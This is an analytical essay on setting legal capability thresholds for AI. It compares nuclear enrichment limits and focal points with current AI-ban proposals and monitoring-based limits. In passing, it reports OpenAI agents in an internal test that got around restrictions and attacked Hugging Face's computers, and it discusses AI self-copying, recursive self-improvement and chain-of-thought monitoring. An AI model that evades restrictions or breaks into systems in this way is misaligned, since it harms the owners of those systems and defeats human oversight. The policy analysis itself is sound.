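Models also improve in jumps. Suppose a developer's best model scores 153 and its next one scores 161. Testers who see only finished models will learn of the crossing when the developer is already 7 points over the line and has used more than half of the margin. Regulators would need either to widen the margin by the size of a typical jump or to test models during training. They would need to widen it again if companies kept their best systems for internal use, because testers would then detect a crossing later.

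A wide margin means the law would ban all systems between 154 and 167, even though by assumption they do no serious harm. Developers who dislike this have a reason to help regulators work faster, since each month saved would raise the capability limit by more than a point.

Nobody can yet calculate such a margin for "human level", because there is no agreed scale for measuring how fast AI is approaching it. Earlier cases of AI passing human level suggest that the margin could vary widely. A regulator who needed nine months to act would have had plenty of time in chess but would have been too late in Go, where the final spurt took six months.

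### Why the legal line for uranium is 20%

Governments have had to draw a line like this for uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5%, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%. The legal line is at 20%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, classes uranium below that line as low-enriched and the rest as highly enriched. Its inspectors aim to detect a diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

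Nothing happens to uranium at 20% that would explain this difference. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the number to a memorandum of 1954. Its author, Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had to recommend what fuel the United States could safely export for research reactors. He considered uranium enriched to 10% safe in any quantity. For higher levels he gave a rough formula for the amount that would produce an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT:

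M = 2 / C^1.7

where M is the mass of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction that is uranium-235. By this formula, a bomb needs about 34 kilograms at 19%, 31 at 20% and 28 at 21%. The danger rises smoothly through the legal line, much as a chess engine's expected score rises smoothly as it passes Magnus Carlsen's rating.

Hafstad nevertheless recommended exports at up to 20%, because research reactors would work nearly as well on 20% fuel as on the weapon-grade fuel that American reactors used. To offset the extra risk, he wanted to limit each country to the amount given by his formula, which is 31 kilograms at 20%. He thought that making a bomb even from that amount would "require the utmost ingenuity".

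The United States abandoned the 20% enrichment limit in 1958 and had exported almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium by 1978, enough for about 700 weapons at 25 kilograms each. It then began returning to fuel below 20%, but nobody revived the limit on quantity, which Brown and Glaser say people had forgotten. Governments today therefore use only the enrichment limit from a compromise that had also limited quantity.

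Specialists still disagree about whether the 20% enrichment limit is low enough. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, independent analysis strongly suggests that a weapon could use uranium enriched to just below 20%. Ed Lyman, who works there, recently re-examined the question in an article that Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) calls excellent.

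### Far away on one scale and close on another

The 20% enrichment line can be defended with a better argument than the one that produced it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) puts about 90% of the effort of making weapon-grade uranium below that level, even though weapon designers are said to prefer 93%. This is because the work consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, and at 20% only four of those 142 remain.

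In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates the share of the enrichment work done at 5% and at 60%, and his method also gives the figure for 20%. The last column applies these shares to a plant that would need a year to produce one weapon's worth from natural uranium, and assumes the plant already has enough partly enriched material.

| Uranium-235 | Share of the work done | Time left to reach 93% |
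|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | none | 1 year |
| 5% | 71% | 15 weeks |
| 20% | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 97% | 10 days |

A country that has enriched uranium to 20% uranium-235 has already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade, though the percentage alone suggests it has barely started. AI regulators could misread a benchmark in the same way. If danger begins at a score of 90, a system that scores 60 may seem to have a third of the way to go, but its developer could be a few weeks from 90 if the early points were the hard ones.

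Measuring the distance in time avoids this problem. Nuclear analysts estimate a country's "breakout" time. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* defines this for Iran as the time it would need to make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, and gives an estimate for February 2020 of 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. A government can compare such a figure with the time it needs to respond. The equivalent for AI would be an estimate of how soon a developer could reach a dangerous capability, which is much harder to make because nobody knows how to calculate the remaining work.

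The table also shows that the 20% line gives inspectors little time on its own. The plant in the example needs five weeks from there, while inspectors may take up to a year to notice that low-enriched uranium is missing, so they also rely on other controls. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists monitors that report enrichment levels directly to the IAEA and limits on the number and type of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A capability limit for AI would probably need similar support, such as regular reports from developers and limits on computing power.

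### Lines that people recognise

A line at 18% or 22% would also have been consistent with the physics, but governments now have a strong reason to keep 20% because everyone else uses it. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of solution a focal point, which parties converge on because each expects the others to notice it.

Schelling's best-known case is the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he points out that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. So the line didn't depend on the size of the explosion, and some military planners saw no reason to treat a small nuclear weapon as special. Yet when Schelling gave the lecture, no country had used a nuclear weapon of any size in war for sixty years.

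Schelling argues that a finer line would have been impossible to hold. In *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length, he asks what a rule permitting *some* nuclear weapons would look like. If each side may use ten, one of them will ask why not eleven. If they may use them only against troops in the field, they have to settle how close to a village is too close. Enemies at war can't negotiate such details, and each will suspect the other of stretching them. A rule of "no nuclear weapons" leaves nothing to negotiate, and he thinks "no gas" worked in the Second World War for the same reason.

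A line that everybody recognises can therefore be better than one that tracks harm more accurately, even though it also forbids some harmless things. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. Schelling recalls that American arms-control and energy experts dismissed the idea without discussion, because they thought even useful nuclear explosions would weaken the feeling that all nuclear explosions are wrong. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, feared that commanders would be tempted to use it and that others would then use larger nuclear weapons.

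The line against using nuclear weapons also grew stronger over time. In 1964, President Johnson reminded Americans that no country had used the bomb against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling believes those years helped make using it such a grave decision. A new limit on AI would have no such history.

Even an old line can erode if somebody sets out to weaken it. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state in the 1950s, thought the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false and wanted to break it down. When American officials discussed using atomic bombs to save a besieged French garrison in Vietnam in 1954, he apparently wanted partly to make such weapons acceptable in later wars. A developer who disliked a limit on AI could similarly start by asking for an exemption where hardly anyone would object, such as in cancer research.

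### Whether "human level" is recognisable enough

Human level is an easy líne to recognize. Most people who hear of AI "smarter than any human" have a rough idea of what it means, but nobody will protest to demand a limit of 154 on a capabilities index. If governments had to choose a line without much discussion, human level would be an obvious candidate.

The parties to an agreement must also be able to tell when someone has crossed the line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the Yalu River, which American bombers did not cross during the Korean War, was on everyone's maps. AI has no equally clear line. People already disagree about whether this year's best models, such as GPT-6 Astra, qualify as AGI. If governments had agreed to stop at human level, they might now be arguing about whether OpenAI had broken the agreement.

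People notice when a machine beats the best human at one task, as Deep Blue did at chess in 1997. But if AI's abilities stay as uneven as they are now, there will be hundreds of such events over many years, and each government could pick a different one as the moment AI reached human level.

Some other limits are closer to the all-or-nothing kind that Schelling favours. Field and colleagues quote a statement agreed at a meeting in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." Copying suits this approach well because a system either has or hasn't copied itself to a computer outside its owner's control, and investigators can often find out which, however clever the system is. It is harder to define what counts as improvement. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues mentioned compilers, the programs that turn code into a form computers can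 run and often make it faster. If an AI system's compiler makes the system run faster, it is hard to say whether the system has improved itself. Developers also already use AI for much of their programming, so they would not be starting from zero AI involvement.

The present level of AI also stands out as a place to draw the line, and governments could agree to ban anything better than today's best system. They would still need a test for what counts as better, and they would have to agree on a date, because the best system changes every few weeks. The level they chose might also have little to do with danger.

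Human-level performance therefore seems recognisable enough to describe an agreement's purpose, but too vague to determine whether a particular system breaks that agreement.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners avoid choosing a capability level by proposing to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that this can't work as law, because a court that can identify the forbidden system only by its result can't act until everyone is dead.

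The objection holds in practice, because a ban has to take effect in time to prevent extinction. Taken literally, it is a little unfair, since "could lead to extinction" is a claim about risk and a court could hear evidence about it beforehand. But the developer would bring its own experts, the judge would have no past extinction to help decide between them, and training might continue throughout the trial.

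The lawyer would instead ban precursor capabilities, which would lead to the dangerous system and which regulators can identify earlier. Examples are the abilities to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Under strict liability, a company would break the law by having a system with such capabilities, even if it meant no harm and took care. Other laws already penalise risky conduct even when the worst result has not occurred. European data-protection authorities, for example, can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has deliberately broken in.

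Penalties matter as much as definitions in this argument. Large companies employ lawyers to work out exactly what each rule allows, and the article compares AI developers with multinationals that legally avoid perhaps 80% of the tax that lawmakers meant them to pay. A country can tolerate that loss, but it might not survive if companies avoided a ban on dangerous AI to the same extent, particularly if they treated the fines as a business expense.

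The article also criticises the European Union's AI Act for forbidding companies to sell or use certain systems while letting them build those systems internally. That gap is a weakness in any line meant to prevent loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of an internal test, so a rule that applied only to products on the market might not have covered them.

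The lawyer cites nuclear agreements as a model of precision because they use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These figures don't limit how much a country may own, which weakens the comparison. The IAEA calls them "significant quantities", and inspectors use them to judge how much missing material would matter. Experts also dispute the figures. Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument that they should be about eight times smaller. Even so, the figures refer to materials that inspectors can weigh, and nobody has a comparable way to measure systematic deception.

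### The specification problem

Someone therefore has to turn each forbidden capability into a test. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed on whether "red lines", limits that should set off a major response, were a good idea. Even supporters saw difficulties, the most basic of which was the specification problem, that the more precisely a government defines a threshold, the less closely it tracks the underlying danger. A researcher who forecasts AI progress said that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

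Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had wanted to stop AI from taking over AI research. A ban on "AI that can replace human researchers" would have captured the worry, but companies and regulators would have disagreed about whether each model qualified. So the drafters might instead have banned any AI that scored 90% on a test of reproducing published research. AI systems have since come close to the maximum score on such a test, yet in July Anthropic still didn't think its latest model was close to replacing its researchers. The ban would have taken effect too early, and its supporters would have struggled to persuade people to trust another one.

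The same test could also allow systems it should prohibit. A developer could legally train a system to be excellent at inventing new methods but poor at reproducing old results.

Several interviewees worried about timing. One said that red lines set too early could hold back useful work, while those set too late are "useless when you actually need them". Another predicted that any threshold chosen now would look silly in hindsight. A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

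Almost all the interviewees supported more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested, for example, requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated. Reporting doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so it can't replace a prohibition where the harm would be permanent. But it allows the prohibition to be less restrictive. In the earlier calculation, regulators could have set the line almost 4 points higher if they had learned of a crossing immediately instead of after three months.

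Traffic law suggests another way to limit the damage from a badly specified threshold, which is to add a vaguer rule that covers dangers the threshold doesn't measure. In England, it is an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. This limit handles most cases quickly, but it catches some drivers who would have got home safely and misses others who are sober but exhausted. Police can charge the exhausted drivers with dangerous driving, a much vaguer offence that depends on what a careful driver would have done.

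A law on AI could forbid systems that people can't reliably control, and also list test scores that count as a breach without further argument. Regulators could then replace a test that had stopped measuring the danger without rewriting the whole law. Schelling's argument suggests that they should do this rarely and on dates fixed in advance, because if the threshold rises each time a new model reaches it, developers will expect it to rise for theirs.

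## Where proposed prohibitions place the line

Six recent proposals would set very different limits on how capable AI may become. *Keep the Future Human* is by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the institute itself published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition, in October 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is before the US Congress.

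The other two come from AI developers, and both appeared on 30 November 2026. One is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The other is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for legislation.

| Proposal | Line | Yardstick | Reason given | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, plus a cap on computing | human experts; computing | human-level AI would lead to AI that nobody can control | systems weak in at least one property | full AGI and superintelligence |
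| Future of Life Institute | superintelligence | all people, at essentially all cognitive tasks | loss of jobs, freedom and control; possible extinction | AI that only matches people | AI far better than everyone at nearly everything |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations in training | computing | nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely | existing applications, smaller models | larger training runs and some research |
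| Sanders and Casar's bill | exceeding people in most domains, being able to disempower humanity, or having a precursor capability | people; particular capabilities | people could not control it | systems with none of these | systems with any one of them |
| OpenAI | a limit that rises over time, with no number yet | distance above people; perplexity and other tests | AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond control | superintelligence below the current limit | anything above it, until safeguards improve |
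| Amodei | capability limits tied to safeguards | safety tests | safety work needs time to keep up | AI at any level with adequate safeguards | AI whose abilities outrun its safeguards |

### Two lines based on human ability

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under that definition, a system that only equalled the best person at every task would be allowed, and so might one that outperformed everyone on most tasks but did very poorly on a few important ones.

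The petition doesn't specify how to test for superintelligence or who would decide whether scientists agree. These omissions matter less in a petition than in a statute, because a petition is meant to be something many people can sign. A law based on it would need a lower threshold or other rules to stop developers before they reached superintelligence.

Aguirre's scheme is closer to a working law because its requirements are graded. A system counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A system strong in only one of the three properties, such as a chess engine, faces no rules on training, and the rules on its use depend on the risk. If it is strong in two, the developer has to register it, make a case that it is safe and let outsiders audit it. If it is strong in all three, the developer needs approval before training and a guarantee of safety before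 release. For now, requiring the guarantee would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to give one.

Aguirre also proposes caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Governments could lift the caps only by international agreement. The cap on running speed is meant to address his worry about staff who work a hundred times as fast as their boss.

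Under these grades, a developer can avoid the strictest rules by making a system weaker in one respect, for example by having it ask permission before every action. But a user can easily restore the system's autonomy by writing a short program that approves each request automatically. A law based on Aguirre's properties would therefore have to cover what people can easily turn a system into, as well as what the developer sells.

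### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

In the summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar's bill initially defined artificial superintelligence as a system that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, their announcement defined superintelligence differently, as AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. The Orlando Advocate reprinted the announcement as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

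The difference could decide whether a system is legal. Suppose testers divide cognitive work into 20 domains, and a system is better than people in nine, equal to them in five and worse in six. The earlier wording would ban the system because it matches or exceeds people in 14 domains, which is surely a broad range. But the system would pass the human comparison in the later wording because it exceeds people in only nine of the 20.

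The sponsors were campaigning against superintelligence, and may have noticed that "match or exceed" would also forbid what most people call AGI. They may also never have settled on the lower threshold. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* already described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence" on 3 September, the same day as the summary that said "match or exceed".

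Neither wording specifies which people to compare a system with. In the example, the system might outperform a typical adult in 18 of the 20 domains but the best living person in only two. Prosecutors would presumably argue for comparing it with the typical adult, and the company's lawyers for comparing it with the best living person. A court would have good reason to want a clearer definition, because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

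### Precursor capabilities

The comparison with people may hardly matter in practice, because the bill also forbids systems well below that level. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples, according to Del Schlangen in the magazine Reason. Two of these are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six, even for use inside the company that built it.

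These clauses fit the view that danger depends on particular capabilities. They would cover a narrow hacking program, which a ban on AI that exceeds people in most domains would not. They would also apply early enough to matter if human-level AI is dangerous mainly because it would design its successors. Common Dreams reports that Casar described this process, recursive self-improvement, as a critical target of the bill.

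Schlangen objects that systems already in use have these characteristics. He quotes the sponsors, who wrote in their announcement that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen writes that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualification. He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

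A defender could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it. Anthropic's figures for August support this reading, since Claude led about a quarter of the company's research but did none of it fully autonomously. That answer doesn't work for hacking, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July plainly got around restrictions and broke into computers.

The best reply accepts most of Schlangen's point but denies that it counts against the bill. Governments often ban products that people already use, as many did with asbestos and leaded petrol. The sponsors cited the summer's incidents as their reason for acting, so it would be odd if their bill allowed the systems responsible. Schlangen has shown that the bill covers much more than its name suggests, and voters should know that. But a broad ban can still be justified if the systems it covers are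 dangerous enough.

This reply doesn't justify the phrase "could lead to", which would also cover faster chips and better tools for finding errors in code. It is also unclear how the ban on possession would treat people who have already downloaded a model with hacking ability, perhaps to look for weaknesses in their own company's network. A better draft would define "greatly" with a number and hacking ability with a test, and would give owners time to comply. The number would bring back the specification problem, but someone who faces prison for recklessness ought to be able to find out whether a system is legal.

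### The pause and the treaty

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations, the same figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

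The bill sets a permanent line above human level, other permanent lines at particular capabilities, and a temporary one at an amount of training computation that developers passed years ago. The temporary line would take effect first. It is crude, but regulators can calculate training computation from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, without judging how intelligent the resulting system is.

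Scher and colleagues rely even more on a computing limit, and theirs is ten times lower. Their treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4. Governments would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and track any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit, so a developer trying to exceed it secretly would need far more chips than it could easily hide.

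This limit would stop developers long before they trained a human-level system using today's methods. It suits an institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to pass quickly through the human range and so has reason to stop well short of it. Nobody can predict how much computing a dangerous system needs, which also favours a low limit. Countries that don't trust each other also need a limit they can verify, and inspectors can count the chips in a rival's data centre.

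A fixed computing limit weakens over time because developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues use two estimates of how fast training efficiency grows. If it triples each year, developers would achieve a 20-fold gain in less than three years and could then build a model as good as GPT-4 within the treaty's limit. If it grows tenfold each year, they could do so in about 16 months. The bill's 10^25 threshold would weaken in the same way if the pause went on for long.

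Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This rule is far more intrusive than a limit on computing, because a large training run needs a building full of chips, while a better training method may need only a few people and a whiteboard. Without the rule, the computing limit would have to keep falling as training methods improved to provide the same protection.

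### OpenAI's moving limit

OpenAI would allow AI to surpass human level but limit by how much. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities themselves grow. The company wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

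It claims that these limits should apply even to a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals people intend. Suppose a government uses such a system to plan its budget. The plans always turn out well, but after a few years no minister can follow the reasoning behind them. Ministers could still reject a plan, but they couldn't tell when they should. They would probably approve everything, and people would no longer be making the decisions.

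A perfectly aligned system might notice this and slow down or explain itself, if people really wanted to stay in control. But people would have to know that the system was aligned, and this is harder to check the further its reasoning goes beyond theirs. OpenAI's limit therefore makes sense as protection against mistaken confidence in alignment, even for someone who doubts that a perfectly aligned system would need one.

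The criteria for moving past the first threshold would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a system is doing and why. Developers currently do much of their monitoring by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A rule might require monitors to catch, say, 99% of the bad behaviour that testers plant. Like the case for a human-level boundary, this kind of limit depends on the relation between people and machines, but monitoring could become inadequate while the machines were still below human level or only once they were well above it.

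OpenAI has not said how far above people AI may go. The company plans to raise the limit as people become more capable, but better AI assistants make people more capable, so improvements in AI would themselves raise the limit. OpenAI also acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If people's ability to understand AI declines, a consistent rule would lower the limit, yet Altman's post describes limits that rise.

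### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

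log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity is about 1.39. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower scores are better.

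Pachocki gives figures for OpenAI's models on the company's main test text, its own internal code. The middle column shows them as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives the right token, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could converse fluently |
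| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| below 0.80 | over 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it has stayed useful while other tests have not. Models soon reach the maximum score on a benchmark, and nobody would learn much by giving GPT-2 most of today's tests. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before anyone knows what the model can do. Regulators would then learn that a model had crossed the line earlier than from tests of finished models, and could use a smaller safety margin.

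Pachocki expects the next window, from 0.70 down to 0.68, to bring abilities that developers may not be testing for. He also thinks that AI could produce many rapid improvements in training methods as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up if developers move as fast as those improvements allow. He therefore proposes common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He gives the 0.70 to 0.68 window as a forecast of when new abilities will appear, and doesn't propose a number for the first limit.

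He admits four weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses progress made after the initial training on text, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. A rule based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around, because a developer could stop at the limit and go on making its system more dangerous by other means.

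The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would make some wrong guesses. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence, so regulators could not tell from the scores alone whether the next hundredth of a point meant a small gain in intelligence or a very large one.

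Perplexity also has no useful human level, which is odd for a measure in a plan to limit AI relative to people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time, so by this measure machines passed human level before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI would have to rely on the other evaluations to work out how much cleverer than people a system with a score of 0.70 is, and those evaluations become less useful over time.

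Outside reactions have been cautiously favourable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing AI but considers it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity would at least partly reflect these efficiency gains, which a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 operations misses.

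### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei doesn't use human level as a line at all. His plan has five parts, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

- developers would assess risks before they release a model, and also when they train it or use it internally;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests;
- evaluators would work inside companies with the same sort of access as employees;
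- companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones;
- the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company completes a new model every six months and uses each to build the next. Adding a 90-day wait to every cycle would cut this from two generations a year to about 1.3. If AI later shortened the cycle to one month, the wait would cut 12 generations a year to three. However fast the research became, the company could complete at most about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

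A speed limit gives people more time to react, which is useful whether danger rises steadily or jumps at some level nobody has identified. But it only slows the approach, and one generation could bring a very large improvement. Amodei's last rule provides the protection against going too far, and its effect depends on where the authorities set the capability limits. Like OpenAI, he postpones choosing the number that is hardest to set.

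Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. It plans to try a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and has delayed initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Casar replied the same day that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

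### Prospects in December 2026

None of the American proposals is law. The Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and will otherwise lapse when that Congress ends in early January. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

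Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could revive legislation that has largely stalled. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. According to Reason, Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would not need to compare AI with people, but its drafters would have to define how much of AI research a machine may do.
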